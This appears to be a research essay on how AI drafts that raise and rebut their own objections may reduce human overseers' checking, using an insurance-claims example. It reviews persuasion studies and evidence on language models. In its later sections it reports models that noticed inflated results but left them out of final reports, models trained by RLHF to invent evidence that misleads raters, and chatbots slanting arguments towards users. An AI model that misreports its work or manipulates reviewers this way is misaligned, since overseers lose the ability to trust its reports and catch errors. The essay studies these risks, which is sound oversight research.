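The effects of explicit warnings are less predictable than the theory suggests. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviewed research on telling people a message's topic and position before they receive it. An earlier synthesis of 12 studies had concluded that warnings make people harder to persuade, but Wood and Quinn report that this kind of warning can also make them easier to persuade. If a draft added that colleagues sometimes cite the empty-house exclusion by mistake, some overseers might dismiss the colleagues and others might think more about the exclusion.

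In 2010 the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains published a meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation. After an attack on their beliefs, inoculated people held them more firmly than people who had received no message (*d* = 0.43) or only supportive messages (*d* = 0.22), where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person ends up with a stronger belief than 67% of people who received no message and 59% of people who received only supportive messages.

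The smaller figure is the better guide to self-objections, because a system that didn't raise and rebut objections would still produce a one-sided draft. It is much smaller than the gap that Lumsdaine and Janis found. Overseers could still change their minds with an effect of this size, but across thousands of claims, some files would stay closed that a colleague could have persuaded them to reopen if the draft had been one-sided.

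Several of Banas and Rains's other results bear on the theory:

- Inoculation protected beliefs equally well against refuted objections and new ones.
- Greater threat did not significantly increase resistance.
- Resistance was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and it declined after about two weeks.

The result on new objections supports Papageorgis and McGuire, and suggests that the failure of refutations alone in McGuire's single-session study was an exception. The result on threat leaves the theory without clear evidence for threat, one of its two ingredients. It also means that the lack of a warning in AI drafts, their most reassuring difference from health campaigns, may not matter much. The overseer's resistance would still be at full strength if an electricity bill arrived after a week, but would probably be weaker if an auditor reopened the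 file three months later.

Fransen and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis included none of McGuire's own experiments, because the published reports lacked the necessary statistics, and that only about half of its studies compared inoculation with supportive messages. Some studies had found no effect or a negative one. Nobody had directly repeated the original experiment, so Fransen, Rains and others did so in a registered report, where a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data.

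The participants were students at three Dutch universities. In the first session, some read essays of 700 to 800 words supporting two truisms, one on the benefits of antibiotics and one on the importance of investing in education. Others read essays of the same length that refuted objections to the truisms, and some read nothing. Two to seven days later, all of them read strong attacks on both truisms. Among the 679 students in the final analysis, reading refuted objections produced more resistance to the attacks than reading supportive essays or nothing, as it had in 1961.

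The design may have made inoculation look more effective than it was. The researchers excluded 188 students who rated either truism below 10, but they collected these ratings after the first-session essays. Students whose beliefs were weakened by the refuted objections could therefore have been excluded before the attack. McGuire's data give some reason to worry about this. Students who read only refutations and no attack averaged 11.30, compared with 12.44 for students who read nothing, though the difference was not statistically significant.

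### Beliefs that the message itself creates

Truisms are very different from insurance claims, on which the overseer starts with no opinion. McGuire doubted that his results would apply even to controversial beliefs. He reasoned that people who know others disagree with them are already motivated to use supportive arguments, and may avoid refutations that remind them how strong the other side is. Supportive messages should then work better, and refutational ones should lose some of their advantage.

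At least one early test went against this prediction. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) applied inoculation to a controversial issue in marketing, and refutational defences still protected opinions better than supportive ones. The experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis is even more relevant, because its programmes had to change listeners' estimates before they could protect the new ones, and the two-sided programme succeeded at both.

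Researchers call inoculation "therapeutic" when they give it to people who do not yet hold the belief or who hold the opposite one. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested such a message in 2017 with about 2,000 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after reading some material. Reading that 97% agree raised the average estimate by about 20 percentage points. When people then saw a misleading petition that suggested widespread disagreement, the gain disappeared almost completely. Adding a general warning about misleading tactics before the petition preserved a gain of 6.5 points, and adding a detailed refutation of the petition preserved about 13.

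The detailed version thus created a belief and protected about two-thirds of it from an attack in the same sitting. A rebutted self-objection would have to do the same. But the refutation addressed the petition that people were about to see, so the experiment provides little evidence about objections that a message never mentions.

In most of this research, another piece of writing challenges the belief. An overseer may instead come across contrary evidence directly, by opening a bill or telephoning a neighbour. Michael Kamins and Henry Assael came closer to this situation in a 1987 study of advertising. People saw a one-sided or two-sided advertisement and then tried the product, which did not live up to what they had read. Those who had seen a two-sided advertisement that rebutted its own objections changed their beliefs less after the trial than those who had seen a one-sided advertisement.

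This result is troubling because people usually trust their own experience of a product more than an advertiser's account of it. If a few refuted objections can weaken the effect of that experience, they might also weaken the effect of a document that contradicts a draft. However, a buyer can blame a disappointing product on bad luck or a faulty sample, while a policy that defines an empty home in plain words leaves less room for interpretation. Inoculation should therefore be most dangerous in decisions that depend on ambiguous evidence, such as whether a claimant is credible or a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

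### Resisting good objections and bad ones

Resistance is useful when the later objection is wrong. An overseer who reopened a sound decision every time somebody complained would waste the company's money and make the homeowner wait. Resistance becomes a problem if inoculated people also reject good objections.

McGuire's experiments could not answer this. After the session he told his students that he had prepared the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes", not necessarily following the evidence, and warned them not to believe anything because they had read it there. Every attack was meant to weaken a belief, and the researchers counted every change of mind as a loss. Some of the truisms now look doubtful. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everyone, for example, so at least one of the attacks that inoculation helped students to resist had a sound conclusion.

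Misinformation researchers have a related dispute about inoculation (often called "prebunking"), which in their field usually means teaching people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players pose as producers of fake news and practise tactics such as impersonating experts and stirring up emotion. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. This could mean that they had learned to spot fakes, or only that they had become more suspicious of all headlines.

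In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using signal detection methods to separate discernment from a general shift in judgment. Players had become more willing to call any headline false, but were no better at telling true headlines from fake ones. In a later signal detection meta-analysis of 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants, Almog Simchon and colleagues found that inoculation, on average, improved discernment without making people more sceptical of everything. That analysis included other kinds of inoculation besides games, and van der Linden, who helped to develop *Bad News*, co-wrote it.

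The meta-analysis draws on much more evidence and suggests that inoculation in general is unlikely to cause blanket scepticism, although the games could still be an exception. Neither finding transfers easily to self-objections. An intervention against misinformation teaches people about tactics they may meet on any topic, without arguing that a particular headline is true or false, whereas a rebutted self-objection defends one answer. Any suspicion it creates will be directed at objections to that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

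To test whether an AI's answered objections make overseers' beliefs harder to change, an experimenter would have to show overseers sound and unsound objections after they had approved a draft, and count how often they reopened the file for each kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 later objections are sound. Overseers who read one-sided drafts reopen the file for 24 of the 30 sound objections and 28 of the 70 unsound ones. Overseers who read drafts that raised and rebutted objections reopen it for 15 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones. The second group distinguishes sound from unsound objections almost as well as the first (d′ is 1.07 instead of 1.09), but needs a stronger objection before reopening the file.

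Their correct decisions rise from 66 to 75 because they ignore more of the unsound objections, which are the majority. But they also ignore 15 sound objections, up from 6. The change would count as a success in inoculation experiments in McGuire's tradition. The company might also consider it a success until it learned how much it had paid out on the nine extra claims.

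## How could an answered objection change how much a reader checks?

A rebutted self-objection could reduce checking in at least four ways. It could settle a doubt that the overseer would otherwise have pursued, make the draft feel complete, lead them to stop looking for faults too early, or make a check seem not worth the effort. It could also increase checking by alerting the overseer to a problem or showing them where to look. The experiments behind these explanations mostly involved other tasks, such as judging products, searching pictures and solving mazes, so they only suggest what might happen in a claims office. Checking less is sometimes the right response, and a short calculation shows when.

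### The reader's own objection

People who disagree with a message may argue against it silently as they read. If the message raises their objection first, they may have less left to argue with. Hass and Linder (1972) tested this idea in three experiments in *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*. In the first, 84 students were warned that someone would try to persuade them. Hass and Linder expected the message to be more persuasive if it acknowledged the students' counterarguments early on, but it was less persuasive. A second experiment, with 134 people, produced the same result. Hass and Linder traced it to the passage meant to acknowledge the counterarguments, which was really a poor attempt to refute them. They concluded that acknowledging or properly refuting a reader's objection may make a message more persuasive, while refuting it poorly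 may make the reader more resistant.

The third experiment, with 150 people, used an unfamiliar issue so that the researchers could control which counterarguments people knew. Participants who received counterarguments beforehand found the message most persuasive when it acknowledged them at the start, rather than at the end or not at all. That version was least persuasive to participants who had received none. Weston, in a dissertation on message structure, similarly predicted that a rebuttal would change more minds than a purely positive case, provided that it contained no opposing argument new to the audience.

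If the same holds for overseers, one draft could have opposite effects on two members of staff. An experienced claims handler thinks of the empty-house exclusion as soon as she reads that the homeowner went abroad. She finds her objection answered in the next sentence and may not check further, in which case the company would lose scrutiny from the person best able to provide it. A new colleague who has never heard of the exclusion learns about it from the draft and becomes more doubtful.

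The quality of the reply matters most for the experienced handler. She will spot the bad reply if she remembers both the exclusion and the definition on page nine, but if she remembers only the exclusion, she has no sign that the reply is bad. Partial knowledge could therefore be the most dangerous kind. However, these results are about persuasion, and someone who finds a reply convincing can still check the policy.

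### A feeling of completeness

A reader who had no objection may still relax on seeing that someone has considered one. Derek Rucker, a marketing researcher, noticed that some shopping websites sorted customers' comments into pros and cons while others printed them unsorted. With the psychologists Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol, he tested whether the format mattered when the information was the same. Kellogg Insight's *What's in a Message Frame?* (2009) describes their five experiments, on products such as toothpaste, a cordless telephone and a pain reliever. The two-sided format did not change how much people liked a product, but it made them more certain that their opinion was correct. In one experiment it also made them more willing to buy.

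*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, gives more detail on an experiment about a mountain bike. Participants who read a message indicating that its source had considered both positive and negative reactions to the bike were more certain of their opinions than other participants. In their analysis, the researchers attributed the difference to how complete the information seemed. This reasoning is sensible, since if someone has looked for drawbacks and found only a few small ones, there are probably not many left to find, but the reader has to trust that the search took place.

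An AI system could produce the same impression with a heading such as "Objections considered" and no additional facts. This would affect checking by making the overseer more certain. According to the review, people who feel certain usually process new information less, perhaps because they feel they need less of it. The overseer might approve the same drafts as before but open fewer documents before doing so. This should happen only when the listed objections look minor or answered, because a serious unanswered objection would give the overseer a reason for doubt.

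Feeling that you have enough information is a poor guide to whether you do. The review cites work by Claire Tsai and colleagues in which people became more confident as they received more information, even when it didn't make them more accurate. In another study, mentally tired people believed they had read a toothpaste advertisement more thoroughly than rested people believed they had, which made them more certain of their opinions. People who approve drafts at the end of a long shift may therefore overestimate how carefully they have read them.

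People become less certain when they notice that information is missing. In a study of bicycles, some participants received a prompt to think about a particular feature before reading a description that left it out. They were less certain of their opinions than those who received no prompt. A draft that listed what the system had not looked into, such as whether the heating was on, might similarly make readers less likely to feel that it was complete.

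Rucker, Petty and Briñol's experiments are useful because they kept the product information the same, so a reader who responded to the format alone had learned nothing new about the product. But the participants were forming preferences, and a preference for a toothpaste cannot be wrong in the way that a decision on a claim can. They also had no policy document to check, so we can only infer that greater certainty leads to less checking.

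### Stopping after the first flaw

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another, an effect they call "satisfaction of search". *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast, which a mammogram and biopsy confirmed as cancer. A later scan showed a tumour in her left breast too. When doctors went back to the original mammogram, they found a sign of it that they had overlooked.

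In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with a task that needs no medical training. They asked people to find all the semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each picture had up to two faces, and some faces blended into the background much better than others. The researchers made several versions of each picture, so that some participants saw a faint face alone and others saw the same face with an obvious one elsewhere in the picture.

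Sixty people without medical training found the faint face 58% of the time when it was alone, but only 48% of the time when there was also an obvious face. Eighteen radiologists showed the same pattern, with 69% and 50%. When the untrained participants missed a faint face, they stopped searching after an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, and after 12.8 seconds if they had already found the obvious one. Those who tended to keep looking after finding one face found more of the faint ones.

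Stopping early is probably not the whole explanation. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier studies in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* and found mixed evidence for it, since people in some studies went on searching and still missed the second target. Finding one target may instead make people look for similar ones, so an overseer who has just read about one exclusion might look for other exclusions and never question the plumber's date. Or the first target may use up attention, as when an overseer puts so much effort into counting the 28 days that little is left for the rest of the claim. More time would not necessarily help in either case.

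An answered objection is more like a false alarm than a real tumour, because the overseer ends up believing that there was no problem. Hollingworth and colleagues note that satisfaction of search is especially harmful when the first finding is a false positive and the missed one is malignant. When the first finding is genuine, missing a second would do less harm in a claims office than in a hospital, because one good reason is enough to refuse a claim, whereas a surgeon needs to know about both tumours.

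Expectations seem to matter too. Adamo and colleagues report that people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first. If the system calls the empty-house exclusion "the one possible objection" rather than one of several, the overseer has less reason to look for others. No one appears to have run the equivalent of the forest experiment with written arguments, though it would be simple. Researchers could plant an error in a draft and compare how often overseers find it when the draft does and doesn't answer an objection to something else.

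### The effort that checking takes

The maze experiments mentioned earlier come from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and accept the AI system's answer when checking does not seem worthwhile. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI system that was generally right 80% of the time.

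Besides the contrast between written directions and a highlighted route, three results fit this account:

- The highlighted route made a clear difference only in the largest mazes, where people would have had most work to do by themselves.
- Fifteen people saw a route that changed colour where it passed through a wall. On average, they accepted none of the wrong answers.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

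A rebuttal written in prose is more like the directions than the coloured route. To test the reply about the neighbour, the overseer must find the clause, read the definition and work out whether a neighbour counts, which is much the same work as checking the claim without the reply. On this account, the reply doesn't make checking easier. It could still reduce checking if it convinced the overseer that an error was less likely, because there would be less to gain from checking.

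Written directions did not increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people careless. This evidence is limited, though, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results, such as by calling the AI system's answers "suggestions" and telling participants that they could reject them. Directions through a maze also contain no assurance that somebody has considered what could be wrong.

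### How an objection can prompt checking

The best-known evidence in favour of stating objections comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). One experiment looked at how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other at how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, people who considered the opposite possibility showed less bias than people told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This held whether the researchers told people to consider the opposite or gave them material that made the opposite more noticeable, as a self-objection does.

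More recent results on brief instructions are less encouraging. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), 293 people rated the guilt of a suspect who was in fact innocent. Encouraging them to try to disprove their own belief did not make their ratings more accurate, although most passed a check on whether they had taken in the instruction. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have been too brief to change an established way of thinking.

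Considering the opposite can also reduce bias without improving how people check. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) suggests that people faced with two possibilities might split the difference, or might feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. An overseer who reacted like this would become warier of every draft, right or wrong, so the acceptance threshold would rise while discernment stayed the same.

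Specific arguments may do more than a general request for open-mindedness. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) invented a study, had participants read about it, and then told them it was made up. They then gave some participants three arguments for the opposite conclusion and asked them to think of more. According to *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), this technique outperformed an older one in which people write explanations for both possibilities before they read anything. Readers can therefore benefit from objections that someone else has written.

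But nobody answered those three arguments. When an AI system rebuts its own objection, it gives the reader a reason for doubt and removes it a sentence later, possibly before the reader has done any thinking. An objection left unanswered is much closer to what Siebert and Siebert tested. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems and hypothesizes that showing people why a prediction might be wrong will keep them from accepting it without due thought.

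The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its presence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts meant to make people think critically as they reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. The "Assumptions" group missed the fewest errors and the "WhatIf" group missed the most. The difference was modest, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. This may be because an assumption gives people something definite to check. An overseer can find out whether the neighbour moved in on 2 January, but one who is asked what would follow if the neighbour had not moved in may keep thinking and never check the evidence.

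### When it makes sense to check less

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account can be written as a rule. Checking a draft is worthwhile when

p × q × L > k

Here p is the chance that the draft is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from a missed error, and k is the time and effort the check takes. (In the earlier formula for the acceptance threshold, k was instead a ratio.) The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

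Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, each missed error causes a loss of 100, and each check uses 5 in the same units. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so the overseer should check every draft. If p, the probability that a draft is wrong, falls below 10%, checking is no longer worthwhile, because it prevents an average loss of less than 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5.

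Now suppose that the system adds rebutted self-objections, and that the overseer can recognise a good rebuttal, meaning one that looks convincing before anybody opens a document. Good rebuttals accompany 90% of correct drafts but only 30% of wrong ones, because wrong answers are harder to defend. For a draft with a good rebuttal, the chance of error is

p = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.78 = 7.7%

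A draft with a good rebuttal has a less than 10% chance of being wrong, so the overseer is right to approve it without checking. A check would cost 5 and prevent an average loss of only 3.85. The overseer should spend their time on drafts without a good rebuttal, which have a 64% chance of being wrong.

If training then makes the system better at defending wrong answers, so that 85% of them come with a good rebuttal, the same calculation gives p = 0.17 ÷ 0.89 = 19.1%. A good rebuttal now barely lowers the chance of error from the initial 20%, so every draft is once again worth checking. An overseer who still assumes the old rate will keep skipping drafts with good rebuttals. The table shows the results for 100 drafts, of which 20 are wrong, when the overseer checks only those without a good rebuttal.

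| | 30% of wrong drafts have a good rebuttal | 85% of wrong drafts have a good rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a good rebuttal | 78 | 89 |
| Wrong drafts among them | 6 | 17 |
| Drafts the overseer checks | 22 | 11 |
| Errors caught | 7 | 1.5 |
| Errors missed | 13 | 18.5 |
| Cost of checks and missed errors | 1,410 | 1,905 |
| Cost if the overseer checked every draft | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Before the change, selective checking is slightly better than checking everything, and after the change it is much worse. Yet the system seems to the overseer to have improved, since fewer drafts look weak and the checks find 1.5 errors instead of 7. The overseer's checks cannot correct this impression, because the additional errors are all in drafts the overseer no longer opens.

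With these figures, skipping the check on a well-defended draft is right only if fewer than 40% of wrong drafts have a good rebuttal, and the safety margin was narrow from the start. An overseer would therefore need a fairly accurate estimate of that share. They can't get one from reading rebuttals, because they would have to know which drafts turned out to be wrong.

A self-objection can also change the other quantities in the rule. If the draft cites the page and quotes the definition, the cost of a check might fall from 5 to 1. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%, which includes the drafts with a 7.7% chance of error. The value of q could rise or fall. A reference to page nine makes the error about the empty house easier to find, but an overseer who stops after reading page nine will miss errors elsewhere. If that lowered q from 0.5 to 0.2 while the cost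 stayed at 5, checking would be worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 25%, and the overseer would do better to skip an average draft than to check it so narrowly.

L is the company's loss, and the overseer may feel little of it. Suppose that a missed error means a loss of only 20 for the overseer, in the form of an awkward conversation with a manager. At a 19.1% chance of error, checking a well-defended draft would save the overseer 1.9 on average, less than the 5 in effort that the check takes. This overseer would skip the check even with accurate figures on how often such drafts are wrong, and the company would bear the losses from the errors.

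## Do language models raise the strongest objections to their own answers?

Language models do not reliably raise the strongest objections to their own answers. They miss many of their own errors, usually confirm their first answer when they reconsider it, and sometimes leave known problems out of their final reports. Reading an answered objection helps an overseer judge whether a draft is correct only if wrong drafts include convincingly answered objections less often than correct drafts do.

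Suppose that a draft recommends paying for the burst pipe, when the definition on page nine means that the company owes nothing. The draft's objection could fail the overseer in three ways:

- The system does not detect the flaw. It has misread page nine, so it objects to something else, such as the plumber's date.
- The system detects the flaw but states a weaker one. Its working mentions the definition, while the draft discusses a late premium.
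- The system states the flaw and rebuts it badly. The draft quotes the definition and replies that a neighbour counts as a relative.

A system may fail to detect the most serious flaw in its answer, or it may detect the flaw and not mention it. The overseer may be unable to tell these cases apart, because the draft contains an objection and a reply in both. A more capable system should detect more flaws, but it may still not mention them if its training rewarded leaving them out.

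### Why models write objections

Language models learn to write from text by people, who often answer objections to their own views. Developers then adjust the models with ratings. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the answer with score *a* is

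P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Some invented scores illustrate how this could affect objections. Suppose a one-sided draft scores 0, and any objection adds 0.5 because it makes a draft look more careful. A draft with a minor objection and a reply then beats the one-sided draft 62% of the time. A draft with a serious objection that the system cannot answer also gains 0.5 but loses 1 because it looks unfinished, so it beats the one-sided draft only 38% of the time. Training on such ratings would push the system towards minor objections with replies, even though no rater asked for that. O'Keefe's persuasion averages are consistent with this, since refuting objections made a message slightly more persuasive and leaving them unanswered made it slightly less so.

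Developers also use AI systems to rate answers, sometimes with a checklist. An item such as "mentions a limitation" is easy to rate because the rater only has to find one. The rater would need to know what is wrong with the answer to judge whether that limitation is the most serious.

Some developers directly instruct their models to present opposing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company instructs Claude, before each conversation on its website, to represent several perspectives where people disagree about the facts or morals of a question. In training, Anthropic also rewards responses that fit a list of character traits, one of which is explaining different perspectives with nuance. These rules concern politics and may or may not carry over to drafts on other subjects, such as a burst pipe.

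To measure the result, Anthropic gave several companies' models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with each pair written from opposite sides. An AI grader scored the responses. "Even-handedness" measures whether both sides got equally thorough and well-supported help. "Opposing perspectives" is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, for example with "however" or "although".

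| Model | Opposing perspectives | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31% | 66% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 acknowledged the other side about equally often, but their even-handedness scores were 28 points apart. Counting caveats is therefore a poor way to measure balance. It is an even worse way to measure the strength of an objection, because a response could get credit for conceding a trivial point. A low score is not always a fault, since some requests were for persuasive essays. These models date from 2025, and Anthropic has continued to report on political even-handedness in its system cards for new models.

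### Self-critiques without a defence

A model's self-criticism can help people find errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts, including summaries the models had written themselves. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

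Each critique pointed out a flaw in the model's own summary, but the model did not then defend the summary, so we can learn little from the result about objections that come with a reply. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good summaries from bad ones with how well they could describe the flaws. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

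### Flaws that the model does not detect

Later research has looked at models that reconsider their own answers without being asked. Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, and often continue after reaching a result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this extra working corrects anything. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models. They used another model to mark every point where the working reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next.

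More than 90% of the reconsiderations confirmed the previous answer. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reconsideration took up 17% to 48% of the reasoning and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because a model should confirm an answer that is right. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If 70% of a model's first answers were right, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points would mean that reconsidering corrected between one in 21 and one in nine of the wrong answers, after subtracting any right answers it made wrong.

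An overseer who learns that a system has reconsidered its answer and stood by it has therefore learned very little. Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong, and that the system stands by 99% of its correct answers and 92% of its wrong ones. Among the answers it stands by, the share that are wrong is

0.2 × 0.92 ÷ (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.184 ÷ 0.976 = 18.9%

The chance of error is still close to 20%. The amount of reconsideration is also not a good guide to difficulty, because Kang and colleagues found that models reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones.

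Newer models are much better at mathematics, but they could have improved without becoming better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained different amounts of reconsideration. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on the most reconsideration than after training on the least. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, with later corrections adding only 0.3 of a point.

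Many drafts that people review are harder to grade than mathematics problems, which have one right answer. The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on work that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It apparently missed the strongest objection to this finding, which was that the output limit had caused the failures.

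Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks of this kind in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Even the newest models' drafts therefore have faults worth raising as objections.

A system also needs to judge which problems matter most. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, studied informal debates between people and language models. The models swayed both their opponents and the audience, but could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a related finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. When teams of experts used the model for biology, it was very useful for reviewing literature but judged the relative importance of technical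 details poorly. In a claims office, such a system might know about both the empty house and a misspelt street name, but object only to the misspelling.

### Errors that a model catches only in someone else's work

A model that misses its own error may still have the knowledge to correct it. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and recorded how often the model still reached the right result. Tsui then calculated

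blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own answer ÷ success after an error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own answers, its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors (1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80). This relative drop is called the model's blind spot. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source, non-reasoning models and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

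Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example answers, at least half contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less.

This last result favours self-objections. A model that writes "However" after its answer may go on to find a real error, even if it learned to write the word only because raters like balanced answers. The benefit depends on whether the model can still change its conclusion, so it would be smaller for an insurance system that must begin with a recommendation and defend it.

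However, planted errors may make models look better at correcting themselves than they are. When Tsui showed models errors they had made themselves but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, which would also limit how much a second copy of the same model could help as a critic. For ordinary mistakes, lack of knowledge could be a bigger problem than the blind spot.

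### Flaws that stay out of the final report

A model's working sometimes shows that it had noticed the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training AI models. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that some would score better by luck.

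Both models noted in their working that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its final report, it mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or just inconsistent.

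Whatever the reason, the most important objection to the results appeared in the models' working but got little or no space in their reports. Someone who read only the reports would have had to think of it themselves. So a model can detect a serious flaw and fail to disclose it properly, but a test of two models on one task is too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

Selective argument is easier to measure in everyday advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about two-thirds of the decisions, they then discussed the question with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The researchers listed 201 considerations, and another AI model recorded which ones the chatbot raised.

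Conlon and Schwardmann report that the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's leaning than one against it. Their regression results imply a smaller gap for a typical argument. This table averages over the two possible leanings, and the second chatbot in it had instructions to help users feel confident in their leaning.

| Chance that the chatbot raised an argument | If it supported the user's leaning | If it opposed the user's leaning |
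|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 40% | 26% |
| Chatbot with instructions to encourage the user | 45% | 15% |

The gap for the ordinary chatbot is about 14 points. The figure of 29 is the sum of the gaps for arguments on each side of a decision. The smaller number also fits the finding that 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised were supportive. That is still a clear slant, and the chatbot could produce the opposing arguments, because it raised the same ones more often with users who leaned the other way. The instructions to encourage users worked mainly by removing opposing arguments and only slightly increased supportive ones.

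The slant followed the user's opinion, whereas a self-objection concerns the system's own answer. But when a claims handler tells the system that she is inclined to pay and asks it for a draft, an objection to the draft may also be an objection to her opinion. The system may then leave out the objections she most needs to hear, and she could not know that a colleague inclined to refuse would have seen them.

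Even so, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no conversation. The convergence was greater when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed the user. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the advice to drive people apart. Talking to the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

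Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Overseers could likewise allow for a system's tendency to choose mild objections, and a slanted selection may leave them better informed than no objections at all. But they would need to estimate the slant fairly accurately. In the experiment, people who used AI tools less than once a week converged less, perhaps because they were less aware of the slant. The conversations also made people more confident in their decisions, including on questions of taste, where nobody could check whether the decisions had improved.

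### Flaws that the model states and rebuts badly

There is less evidence about objections that identify the right flaw and then dismiss it with a bad reply. The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. They asked people to judge work that a model produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human ratings. The work consisted of short computer programs and answers to questions about long passages, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each one.

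After training, the model convinced people more often without being right more often. The missed-error rate rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. On the questions, the trained model got better at selecting or inventing evidence and at building consistent arguments for wrong answers. It hadn't been told to mislead anyone, but it had learned to produce answers that raters approve of, and raters under time pressure sometimes approve of errors.

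This kind of change ruined selective checking in the earlier calculation, where training raised the share of wrong drafts with a good rebuttal from 30% to 85%. A model that can invent evidence for a wrong answer can presumably also invent evidence to rebut an objection, such as a policy clause that counts neighbours as relatives. But Wen and colleagues did not examine replies to objections separately from other arguments, so their experiment suggests that bad rebuttals are likely but doesn't show how common they are. Kang and colleagues found that models often stand by wrong answers, but they classified the answers and not the reasons, so their data don't distinguish a model that dismissed the right objection from one that never thought of it.

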